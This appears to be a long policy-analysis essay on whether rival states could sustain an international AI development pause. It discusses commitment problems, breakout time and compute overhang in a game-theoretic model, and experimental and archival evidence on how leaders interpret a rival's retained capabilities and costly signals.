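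In *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), Charles Glaser replies that uncertainty is a poor reason to assume the worst, since doing so worsens the security dilemma. He thinks states can learn about a rival's motives from its choices, such as accepting arms control or buying defensive weapons when offensive ones would be more effective. In Kydd's model, a rival needs to believe only that cooperation is likely enough to make restraint worthwhile, and costly gestures can persuade it of this. Glaser and Kydd can both reply to Copeland that a small chance of future hostility may not justify the certain harm of conflict today. Yoder accepts that a state's rising power makes reassurance difficult, but he thinks screening and limited containment can make signals at least partly credible.

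Evidence could settle some of this. Whether surrendering chips hurts a violator more than a peaceful state depends on what else the violator has, which inspectors may be able to discover. There is some historical evidence on how often governments turn aggressive after gaining power, although the cases are few and none involves an advantage as large as the one Patell and Guest describe. Psychologists and political scientists can test whether real officials update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires.

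No amount of data would settle other parts of the dispute. Rosato asks whether a state can be confident of another's intentions, while Glaser asks whether it has enough information to choose a sensible policy. They could agree that a rival is 85% likely to be peaceful but disagree about whether to trust it, because they differ on how much risk a government may take with its country's survival. In a pause, the decision to trust a rival would also depend on how much harm it could do before anyone could stop it.

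## How does the time a breakout would take change the reading?

### A peaceful rival can still be a threat

A government may read its rival's aims correctly and still have good reason to worry about the chips the rival keeps. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back without risk, but would rather that both lived in peace than fight a duel. Although they understand each other perfectly, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone, because he would gain by breaking the promise and there is no sheriff to punish him. This inability to bind oneself to a promise that one may later gain by breaking is called a commitment problem.

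Repeated dealings usually help people keep promises, because someone who cheats today loses tomorrow's cooperation. They don't help when cheating leaves the victim unable to retaliate. In an AI pause, this could happen if a secret breakout let one side dominate the other for good. If the lead were smaller or temporary, the victim could still retaliate, and ordinary reciprocity might be enough.

Fearon also argues that no peace agreement will hold if the advantage of attacking first is greater than the combined damage of war to both sides. Suppose a state has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40% chance if it waits for the other side to attack, and that war would do each side damage worth a tenth of what is at stake. Attacking first adds 30 percentage points, more than the combined damage of 20, so at least one side will want to attack whatever they agree. If attacking first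 added only 15 points, there would be terms that both sides would keep. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages were often large enough to rule out any agreement. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently believed strongly in attacking first, he did not find them reasoning that this alone made war unavoidable. He thought states more often fight preventive wars, attacking because they expect a rival to grow stronger and then demand new terms.

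Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced preemptive and preventive war to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. A state that will be stronger next year has to satisfy its rival today with promises about next year, when it will no longer have a reason to keep them. In his model of patient states, war follows if the expected shift in the chance of winning exceeds *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If fighting would destroy 20% of the prize, a sudden shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war, while a smaller one leaves room for a bargain.

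Powell also considered disputes over things that are themselves a source of power, such as a mountain pass. States can trade territory peacefully as long as each concession changes the military balance only a little, but war becomes likely when the next concession would change it sharply. Chips are similar because the parties bargain over them and would also use them in a breakout. Whether a rival's reserve is tolerable depends on whether it could bring a sudden jump in power, and how soon. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that such commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

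### Breakout time and the response window

A rival's breakout time matters because it limits how long a government has to detect a breakout and respond before the rival gains its advantage. Suppose inspectors would take five months to notice a breakout, and the government would need another three to confirm the finding and restart its own programme. If the rival needed 12 months to break out, the government would finish with four months to spare. If the rival needed only six, the government would be two months late. The government can therefore safely give the rival the benefit of the doubt only in the first case, even though the rival's aims are the same in both.

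Some theoretical work supports considering how long a breakout would take. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which a strong state sees only imperfect evidence of a weaker state's progress towards a new weapon. The estimated time to completion predicted preventive war better than the existence of the programme did.

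A reserve of working chips shortens both the time its owner needs to break out and the time it needs to respond to somebody else's breakout. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is likely to be more stable if the chips only help to verify what their owner is doing than if they block forbidden work. With verification alone, a state could defect overnight, but its rival could follow at once. If the chips block forbidden work, a state that has secretly learned to defeat the block can build a lead while its rival is still trying to unlock its own chips. Verification alone may not be more stable if a violator could do something decisive within hours.

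A proposal from September 2026 would base the limit on breakout time, rather than freezing AI at today's level or capping the size of training runs. The parties would set the limit so that a skilled and well-funded team, starting from permitted models, would need at least two to three years to develop gravely dangerous ones, meaning models that can improve themselves without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. The proposal follows the example of the nuclear deal that aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb.

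There are two reasons for choosing such a long period. First, existing models help to build their successors, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system should take less time than the fifth before it, and even a harmless model may leave too little time. Second, forecasts of AI progress are poor. An agreement designed to give three years may give only one, which might be enough for slow institutions, but an agreement designed to give one year may give only four months. The parties would also adjust the limit as conditions changed. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, for example, they would withdraw the strongest permitted model or reduce the number of chips that any one owner may hold.

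The target would be hard to meet. The same proposal guesses that self-improving AI is one to two years away at current rates, so it favours destroying the weights of the strongest models, including GPT-6. A developer could then restart from freely downloadable models, which the proposal puts six to eight months behind the leaders. Adding the two ranges gives 18 to 32 months, so destroying weights might not secure even the two-year minimum, and the owner could have hidden a copy. Limits on chips would have to provide the remaining time.

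### Why closing a six-month gap can take a year

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) how a response window might change during a pause. Gan describes a leader whose AI can already automate the engineering of AI systems and a follower six months behind. At full speed, the leader would need 18 months to get from there to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan took these figures from the AI Futures Project and uses them as illustrative inputs, not estimates.

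Suppose the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's methods. Diffusion is fast while there is much to learn and fades as the gap closes, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by itself. If its own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs to draw level is:

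catch-up time = lead × (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

Here *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion at the start, divided by its progress from its own research. If diffusion contributes four times as much as the follower's own research, the catch-up time is about twice the lead. In Gan's full calibration, research also speeds up as models improve. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's early progress in that calibration, and the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month lead.

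### The two conditions for a pause

Gan then asks whether both countries would join a pause and keep to it. Each can pause or secretly advance, and both face the same payoffs.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 20% | 0.6 |

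In these calculations, survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split equally if both pause or both race. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out. Each country prefers a pause to a race but would gain even more by cheating unnoticed. Both know all of this about each other, so neither misreads the other and the only problem left is commitment.

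The pause depends on the threat that a country which discovers a breakout will restart its own programme. The threat is credible because restarting gives that country a payoff of 1.0, while waiting gives it only 0.6.

Monitoring produces evidence of a breakout randomly, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The chance of at least one finding within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A side gets 2.5 if it complies, 1.0 if it cheats and the other side finds out in time, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other side does not. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5. This deterrence condition requires *m* to be at least 0.383 ÷ *w*. With a window of 12 months, that is 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

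The participation condition requires each country to gain at least as much from a pause as it loses to monitoring. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, and monitoring takes away 27 × *m*, so *m* cannot exceed 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating takes away more than the pause adds.

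The monitoring makes cheating unprofitable with only a 32% chance of discovery, so a violator who went ahead anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries spent as much as they were willing to on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would go unnoticed for the full 12 months about half the time. A government that believes its rival makes the same calculation can accept this risk, but one that fears a reckless rival would want far more monitoring than either side in the model would pay for.

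### Why the agreement runs out

While both countries comply, neither one's best model improves, so the gap between the two models stays the same. But new chips keep arriving, and this growing stock is the compute overhang. In Gan's baseline, compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every 12 months because extra chips bring diminishing returns. After two years the follower has 16 times as many chips and four times the research capacity. A breakout in month 24 therefore starts from the same models as one on the first day but moves faster.

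| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter it | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls to about half its starting length over two years, rather than to a quarter, because extra chips do not speed up diffusion. It drops below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the two countries cannot sustain the pause voluntarily. In month 24 they could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would cost so much that each would prefer the race, which is worth 1.0.

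An analyst who compared only the two countries' models would see no reason for alarm during this time. Setting a fixed standard for inspectors at the outset would not help either, because detecting a breakout within ten months is soon enough on the first day, when the follower needs 12 months, but too late a year later, when it needs 8.61. New chips that comply fully with the agreement are therefore more worrying late in a pause than early in it, even if their owner's intentions have not changed.

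In this model, the follower's catch-up time changes as compute grows. It would stay the same if the parties stopped adding chips, as the production limits in MIRI's draft would nearly require. Plan A lets compute grow, but under joint control. Better algorithms would also shorten breakout time. Gan assumes that research on them stops along with everything else, but if they kept improving at the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, inspectors would each year have to watch for clusters a third the size of the previous year's.

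### Cheaper monitoring, closer rivals and shared safety research

The cost of monitoring changes the result more than almost anything else. At half the cost, the critical window shrinks to 3.45 months and the pause lasts until month 31.8, when it is too late for a breakout to succeed before the pause's planned end at month 36. At double the cost, no agreement is possible even on the first day. A slow government response also shortens the pause. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme, the pause is sustainable only to month 14.8, and if it needs two months, only to month 10.9. The pause is also sustainable only to month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

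Rivals that are more alike have less time. Gan kept the six-month gap but varied how much the follower relies on its own research.

| Follower | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which the pause is sustainable |
|---|---|---|
| 81% of progress from diffusion (baseline) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% from diffusion | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| No diffusion, just keeping pace | 6.0 | Never |
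| No diffusion, same compute as the leader | 4.4 | Never |

The baseline follower is weak. Its research equals what the leader could do with 1.7% of its own chips. A great power with a large chip stock and good researchers would probably belong lower in the table, so I think 18.9 months is generous for most pairs of serious rivals. Halving the cost of monitoring would let even the follower in the last row join an agreement, since 4.4 months is more than 3.45.

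If the two countries are exactly level, a secret advance puts the violator ahead at once, so how long a pause can last depends on how big a lead the violator needs. Gan measures this lead in months of full-speed progress. If a six-month lead is decisive, no pause is sustainable. If the violator needs a 12-month lead, the pause lasts until month 12.4, and if it needs the full 18 months, until month 22.8.

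A pact can also fail because the gap between rivals is too wide. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. One reason may be that a larger lead leaves the follower with less to gain from a pause and more temptation to break out. By Gan's numbers, if the leader would win 55% of strategic control in a race instead of half, the pause is sustainable only to month 10.8, and at 60% only to month 2.9.

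The parties could also extend the pause by agreeing to do equal amounts of safety research and letting each other verify it. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game reduces it to 6.8% and raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months and the pause lasts until month 25.5. The gain disappears if verifying the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%. It also depends on the assumption that the safety work doesn't advance capabilities. If the same engineers and experiments served both purposes, shared safety research could also shorten catch-up time.

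### Where the numbers could mislead

Gan acknowledges that he has no evidence for the values he gives to survival and control, so the month in which the pause ends depends on his choices, though the shrinking catch-up time does not. That month also depends heavily on the game's catastrophe risks, which are much lower than those in his own simulation, where a compliant 36-month pause carries a 2.3% risk and a race 80%. If a race is that dangerous, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout, so at first its threat to restart is empty and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. A race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the pause is sustainable from then until month 10.4. If AI is much less dangerous, with a 28% risk in a race, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth so little that it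 lasts only to month 0.1. A government that loudly warns of extinction may therefore find it harder to convince a rival that it would ever restart.

I most doubt the assumption that a temporary lead is decisive. Gan assumes that the frozen leader loses its strategic position when the follower catches up. Yet in his simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day and goes unanswered for all 36 months still loses the race. Once it is ahead, it has nobody to learn from, and the leader, which restarts on schedule with far more research capacity, reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. If winning means getting there first, this breakout fails, and a government that abandoned the pause to prevent it would be reacting to a nonexistent danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead treats the winner's advantage as a variable from 0, where coming first brings no advantage,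 to 1, where the winner takes everything. Adding that variable to Gan's game would show how much his result depends on assuming that a temporary lead is decisive.

The cost of monitoring covers only resources, not the secrets inspectors might learn, which Vaynman and Volpe considered the main obstacle to controlling technologies with many uses. If the parties counted that risk too, they would accept less monitoring and need a longer window. However, Gan notes that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier, because a country that cheated would also lose future agreements. His game covers only a single round, in which a mutual race remains possible even under conditions where a pause could work.

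### Adding doubt about the rival's intentions

Both countries in Gan's game know each other's payoffs, so neither has to wonder whether the other is peaceful, frightened or planning a violation. The time a breakout would take matters even more when countries are unsure of this.

Suppose the leader thinks the follower may be a determined violator, which will break out whatever the chance of discovery, rather than a normal follower, which would comply. After 12 months, a pause with a normal follower is worth 1.30 to the leader, as in the table above. With a determined violator, the leader has a 32% chance of discovering the breakout in time and getting 1.0, and a 68% chance of getting 0.6, for an average of 0.73. Subtracting the 1.20 it has spent on monitoring leaves about −0.47. A race is worth 1.0, so the leader should stay in the pause only if it thinks the chance of facing a determined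 violator is below about 17%. That limit is more than 25% at the start of the pause and falls to about 2% by month 18.

The leader may have learned nothing bad about the follower in those 18 months. But a suspicion the leader could reasonably ignore in the first month has become a reason to leave the pause, because the follower could now do more before anyone stopped it. Observers and the follower might then conclude that relations had worsened or that the leader had planned to quit all along. The follower might also see the leader's growing nervousness as preparation for a breakout.

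False alarms add to the difficulty. In Gan's model, every finding is true and public. If monitoring also produced one false finding in every 100 months of compliance, a 36-month pause would have a 30% chance of at least one. A government with time to spare could investigate before acting, but investigating uses up the response window just as a slow restart does. In the model, two months of delay brought the last sustainable date forward by eight months. Late in a pause, a government may not have time both to check the evidence and to act on it.

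*Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models competing firms, finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if and only if its rivals stopped. If firms cannot reliably observe whether their rivals have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the others will quit first.

Better information does not always save an agreement. Powell notes that Britain was unsure of Hitler's ambitions in the 1930s and made concessions that might have satisfied a more limited opponent. Britain went to war after it had become surer of his ambitions, because it was unwilling to give him what he wanted. Inspections that revealed a determined violator would rightly end a pause too. Fearon adds that doubts about motives can make a commitment problem worse, but that removing them would not solve it. A longer breakout time helps with a rival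 that could gain enormously by changing course later, but proof of its good intentions today does not.

### When knowing a rival's strength is dangerous

Gan's monitoring reveals only whether the other country is cheating. Real inspections would probably also reveal how strong it is, and that knowledge can increase the danger if the pause breaks down. Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled a race between two states that each divide their effort between speed and safety. The winner deploys the technology, and if it has neglected safety, the resulting disaster harms both. They compared three versions of the race, in which each state knows neither side's capability, only its own, or both.

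Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race was never more dangerous when no state knew anyone's capability, even its own, than when each knew only its own. Whether it was safer for states to know each other's capability too depended on decisiveness, meaning how surely a small lead in performance wins the race. When luck plays a large part, open information reduces the risk, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. But when a small lead decides the race, open information is more dangerous, because states that discover they are nearly level both cut back on safety.

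In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins, the leader's level of safety equals the gap in capability divided by the enmity between the states, up to a maximum of 1. Safety and enmity both run from 0 to 1, and enmity measures how much a state minds if the other wins. With enmity at 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. If the gap narrows to 0.09, the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

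Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with four historical cases. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they did not have, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviets had four. Honest disclosure might have slowed that race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed both governments that they were close, and the Americans rushed to launch their own satellite within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons and avoided setting off a race. Most states that knew they were far behind the nuclear powers accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. There is only one case for each combination of openness and gap, so the cases illustrate the model but do not test it.

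The model does not include agreements, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information may work differently when each state can make its restraint depend on the other's. Information about compliance supports a pause, as it does in Gan's game. But two nearly equal rivals who believed a small lead would be decisive would have the least time to respond to a breakout and the most to fear from learning how close they were. They would want inspectors to confirm that no forbidden work was under way while revealing as little as possible about how quickly each side could resume it. Yet each government would also need an estimate of its rival's breakout time to know how much monitoring is enough.

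## How do people and governments judge a rival's intentions in practice?

The calculations so far assume an observer who notices the right facts and gives each its proper weight. Political scientists have tested this assumption against government archives, laboratory games and survey experiments. Almost all their evidence concerns threats, troops and treaties, so it applies to an AI pause only by analogy.

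### What leaders and intelligence services look at

In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to reconstruct how the Carter administration judged the Soviet Union as détente collapsed, how the Reagan administration judged it at the end of the Cold War, and how Britain judged Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She compared three explanations. The capabilities thesis is that observers infer intentions from an adversary's weapons, and the behaviour thesis is that they infer them from its actions. Yarhi-Milo's own thesis, selective attention, is that leaders and intelligence services pay attention to different things.

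Yarhi-Milo found strong support for selective attention and mixed support for the other two. Intelligence organisations concentrated on the adversary's military inventory, which they came to know well over the years, and used that knowledge to predict the adversary's intentions. Leaders relied more on their existing beliefs and on vivid personal impressions. In her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), she adds that leaders paid less attention to the kinds of state behaviour that are informative according to the main theories. Leaders also often ignored their own experts' evaluations, according to Debenedetti's *Q&A* with her (2016).

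During an AI pause, a government's intelligence agency and its president could reach opposite conclusions about a rival. Suppose the rival adds 20,000 idle chips in the month after a friendly summit. The agency becomes more suspicious because it has counted the chips, while the president becomes less suspicious because of the summit. If the rival then surrendered the chips, it might reassure the agency without much affecting the president, who makes the decisions. The agency's analysts, if they predict intentions from what they can count, would probably also give too much weight to chips and power lines and too little to algorithms and staff.

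Three cases cannot establish how governments in general behave. All the observers were American or British, and two of the cases concern the same adversary. Yarhi-Milo studied which evidence officials used, which is a separate question from whether their conclusions were right.

### Which signals people believe

Experiments can isolate the effect of a single signal. Quek tested the four kinds of costly signal on 1,707 American adults, recruited in December 2017 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All read that country X had threatened war unless country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each then read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10, where 10 means extremely costly. They rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

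| Kind of cost | Average rating at no cost | At low cost | At high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost, a low-cost signal was no more credible than one with no cost. The exception was reducible costs, which the sender recovers by keeping its word. These raised credibility even at the low level. Quek sees the other three results as support for Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal looks like weakness. If the same holds for reassurance, a state that gives up a small share of its chips would earn no more trust than one that only promises to comply.

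Installment costs did worst, with a high-cost rating only 0.35 points above the free one, a difference that chance could explain. That would be discouraging for a pause, because the cost of continuing verification comes in installments. But Quek had only about 140 people in each group. Judging by the variation in their answers, an experiment of that size would miss a true difference of 0.35 points about two times in three, so installment costs may work better than they appear to.

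The table's "no cost" column is a bigger problem for the theory. In all four no-cost versions, X bears no cost whatever it does. Quek assigned people to them at random, so the ratings should have been about equal, but they range from 3.11 to 4.45. That 1.34-point gap is larger than the gain from a high cost in every row except the last. The wording of a signal therefore mattered about as much as its cost. Wording also explains part of the apparent strength of reducible costs, which had the lowest rating at no cost and drew level with tied hands at high cost.

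Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell which part of a signal influenced a rival. Quek's examples include a Soviet intelligence report during the Cuban missile crisis that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. Preparing hospitals is a reducible cost because it would limit the losses if war came. Nikita Khrushchev received the report just before he proposed a settlement, but he had also just learned that US forces were on high alert and that an American journalist thought an attack on Cuba was imminent.

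People may also say they believe a signal and then not act on it. In an earlier experiment (2016), Quek had people play a game for money, online and in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Senders who were more willing to fight were more likely to pay for a signal. In theory, only those senders should have paid, so payment would have proved their resolve. Yet receivers backed down equally often whether or not the sender had paid.

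### Building trust in the laboratory

These experiments tested whether people believe a threat. Far fewer have tested whether they believe a reassurance, which matters more in a pause.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned Kydd's theory of reassurance into a laboratory game. A peaceful player gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 for cheating alone, 0 if both cheat and −1 for cooperating while the other cheats. A hostile player's payoffs are the same, except that it gets 2 for cheating alone and 1 for mutual cooperation. Neither player knows the other's type. They play two rounds, and the first is for smaller stakes, so a player can use it to show good faith.

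As with the concessions in Kydd's theory, the stakes of the first round must be high enough to tempt a hostile player to cheat but low enough for a peaceful one to risk cooperating. With these payoffs, if each player thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is peaceful, the first round must be worth between 40% and 67% of the second. If each thinks the chance is 10%, the range shrinks to between 20% and 25%. A suitable range always exists, as Kydd argues, but when trust is low, a small misjudgement of the stakes is enough to miss it.

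As Kydd predicted, peaceful players recognised each other best at intermediate stakes. But they cooperated much less than his theory implies, and pairs of peaceful players often ended up competing. Even the most credible signals left them with considerable doubt. Low initial trust also made peaceful players much less likely to cooperate with each other, whereas in Kydd's theory smaller first steps make up for mistrust.

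Such doubt may be reasonable when other people are unpredictable. Suppose that 90% of peaceful players cooperate in the first round, but so do 30% of hostile ones. A player who initially thought the other was 20% likely to be peaceful should raise that to 43% after seeing them cooperate. These payoffs make cooperation worthwhile only above 50%, so the player should still refuse. A player who began at 40% would reach 67% and cooperate. A little unpredictability can therefore make initial trust decisive, even for people who follow Bayes' rule exactly.

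Observers may also respond more strongly to threatening acts than to reassuring ones. In *Quick on the Draw*, Kim (2022) ran a survey experiment on how Americans interpret changes in another country's army. Respondents saw mobilising even a small part of the army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory. Kim attributes this to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good.

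Part of the difference could be sound judgement, because a hostile state can withdraw troops today and send them back next month. A state can also restart chips that it has switched off or stored, but destroyed chips are harder to replace. An experiment that compared reversible with irreversible withdrawals could show how much of the difference is bias. If Kim's result carries over to a pause, reactivating a few idle chips could undo the goodwill gained by shutting down many.

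Fear seems to account for much of the aggression in such experiments. In one, American adults watched CNN interviews in which experts described economic ties with China positively. These participants launched fewer preemptive strikes against Chinese opponents, and most of the strikes were defensive. Information about the overall relationship can therefore change how people treat a rival, even if they learn nothing new about the rival's weapons.

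### When prior beliefs outweigh the signal

The experiments closest to the case of a pause with retained capabilities concern the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which limited uranium enrichment but let Iran keep some of its equipment. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments about the agreement, conducted on members of the American public. The people most likely to change their minds in response to costly signals were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals drove opinions further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, in which people accept or dismiss evidence depending on whether it fits their general outlook.

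People can diverge in this way without being biased. Suppose a peaceful state is three times as likely as a hostile one to make a certain concession. By Bayes' rule, an observer who was 60% confident that the state was peaceful should become 82% confident after seeing the concession, and one who was 10% confident should become 25% confident. The gap between them grows from 50 points to 57.

Observers can also disagree about what a concession means. Someone who thinks a hostile Iran was as likely to sign the agreement as a peaceful one has no reason to change their opinion of Iran when it signs. To show bias, an experimenter would have to ask people how likely each kind of government was to sign, preferably before they knew whether it had, and then check whether their opinions changed as much as their answers implied they should.

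Whichever explanation is right, a government that gives up chips in a pause may mainly reassure foreigners who already trusted it, while the officials who most need persuading barely change their minds.

Group discussion may make this worse. Kertzer and co-authors compared individuals with small groups in a large experiment on judging an adversary's resolve. Groups started with significantly higher estimates and changed them less when new information arrived. The higher starting point may explain some of the smaller change, since evidence that raises a 50% estimate to 67% should raise an 80% estimate only to 89%. But governments usually judge rivals in committees, so experiments on individuals probably overstate how much a signal would change a government's estimate.

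Prior beliefs may also change for reasons unrelated to the rival. Surveys in the United States, China and Russia indicate that people become more hawkish when they think of their own state as powerful, even if they are doves by temperament. So a country that pulled ahead in AI might favour a harder line on its rival's chips without learning anything new about the rival.

The findings from games with known rules are the strongest evidence here against the idea that people update as the theory requires. Receivers in Quek's game ignored a payment that should have been conclusive, although they may have doubted that senders understood the game. The Iran surveys and the group experiment are easier to reconcile with Bayes' rule, because participants could reasonably disagree about how a hostile state would act.

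### Imagining the other side's point of view

An obvious remedy is to ask officials to imagine how the rival sees the situation. An American analyst might then realise that Chinese officials see a data centre they keep in reserve as a precaution against American cheating.

The experiments are less encouraging. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024) studied security-dilemma thinking in China and the United States and found that taking the other side's perspective could have opposite effects, depending on what people already believed about that side. This makes sense if people imagine the rival they already believe they face. An analyst who thinks the rival is frightened would imagine its fear, while one who thinks it is planning a breakout would imagine the plan in more detail. Trying harder to take the rival's perspective could then make both analysts more confident without bringing them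 closer to agreement.

In a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, Abbe (2026) also warns that perspective taking carries risks. She reviews research on cultural differences and similarities in judgement, and argues that US policymakers need to understand them to avoid mirror imaging, the assumption that the other side thinks as they do. Researchers can rarely tell whether greater effort makes judgements more accurate, because a rival's true intentions are often still disputed decades later.

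### What public samples can show about officials

Most of these experiments used members of the public, usually Americans. Officials have more information, more experience and more at stake.

The best evidence that these results also apply to leaders comes from Israel. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and compared their responses with the public's. Both tying hands and sinking costs made a country appear more resolved to both groups. Leaders' judgments varied with their general views on foreign policy rather than with their military or political experience. A hawkish general and a hawkish newcomer might therefore interpret a rival's stock of chips similarly.

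In decision experiments, sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone to common reasoning errors as ordinary citizens, and more inclined to persist with a course of action because they had already spent money on it. During a pause, a government that had paid for a reserve of chips and engineers might therefore keep it after the fear that prompted it had passed, and its rival would look for a strategic reason that did not exist.

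Public opinion can also influence officials directly. *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies* (Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo, 2020) reports an experiment that described a crisis to Israeli legislators and randomly varied what they were told about public opinion. The legislators were more willing to use force when told that the public supported it. A democratic government could therefore find it harder to stay in a pause if the public believed the pause was a trick, whatever the government's analysts thought.

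Surveys of the public are good for finding out whether changing a signal has an effect, and in which direction. They are poor at predicting how large the effect would be inside a government, where people see classified evidence, argue with colleagues and have dealt with the same rival for years. An experiment on Israeli legislators is also weak evidence about China's leaders, who reached office by another route and answer to different people.

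### An experiment on retained capabilities

No published survey experiment or wargame appears to have tested how people interpret the capabilities a rival keeps during an AI pause, though the existing methods could test this with little change.

Participants would read that two countries had paused AI development and that inspectors had listed the capabilities one of them had kept. The experimenters would randomly vary the details.

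| What varies | Possible versions | What a difference in answers would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Capability kept | Idle chips, model weights, research team | Whether people worry most about what is easiest to count |
| Amount given up | None, a tenth, most of it | Whether small concessions earn any trust |
| Reversibility | Switched off, stored abroad, destroyed | Whether Kim's negativity bias persists when a state cannot undo its concession |
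| Breakout time | Three months, 12 months | Whether people confuse a dangerous capability with a hostile purpose |
| Country | Unnamed, United States, China | How much prior beliefs about the country matter |

Each participant would estimate the chance that the country was planning a breakout, once before reading the inspectors' list and once after. Before reading it, they would also estimate how likely a country would be to keep such a capability if it was planning a breakout, and how likely if it meant to comply.

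Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 25% chance that a country is violating the pause, and that 90% of violators would keep spare chips, compared with 45% of compliant countries. If she learns that the country has kept its chips, she should raise her estimate to 40%. If she raises it to 60%, she has overreacted by her own standards. A colleague who starts at 70% and thinks both kinds of country would certainly keep their chips should stay at 70%, even if that looks stubborn. Comparing each analyst's new estimate with the one implied by their own assumptions would separate bias from honest disagreement, which the Iran experiments could not do.

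Participants should also be asked why they think the country kept the capability, with insurance as one of the possible answers. Otherwise the experimenters could not tell whether participants had mistaken a frightened state for a violator.

The hardest part would be recruiting enough officials. If their answers varied as much as those in Quek's tied-hands experiment, the study would need about 200 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference on his seven-point scale, and the Knesset has only 120 members. Each official would therefore have to judge several scenarios, and the experimenters would need to run the same study with the public to learn how much the two groups differed.

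A wargame could test Yarhi-Milo's archival findings. On each team, analysts would receive an inventory of the rival's chips while the leader met the rival's leader in person. In some games the rival would have secret orders to break out of the pause, and in others it would keep the same chips only as insurance. Because the experimenters would know the rival's true purpose, they could measure whether the analysts or the leader judged it more accurately, which the archives seldom reveal.

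## What did rivals infer from capabilities kept during earlier pauses?

In a few past pauses, outsiders eventually learned much about a rival's intentions, because insiders defected, governments opened their records or an army searched the sites. Five of these pauses concerned nuclear tests, germ weapons, Iraq's arsenal, the Provisional IRA's guns and Iran's centrifuges, and only the Iranian case is still unresolved.

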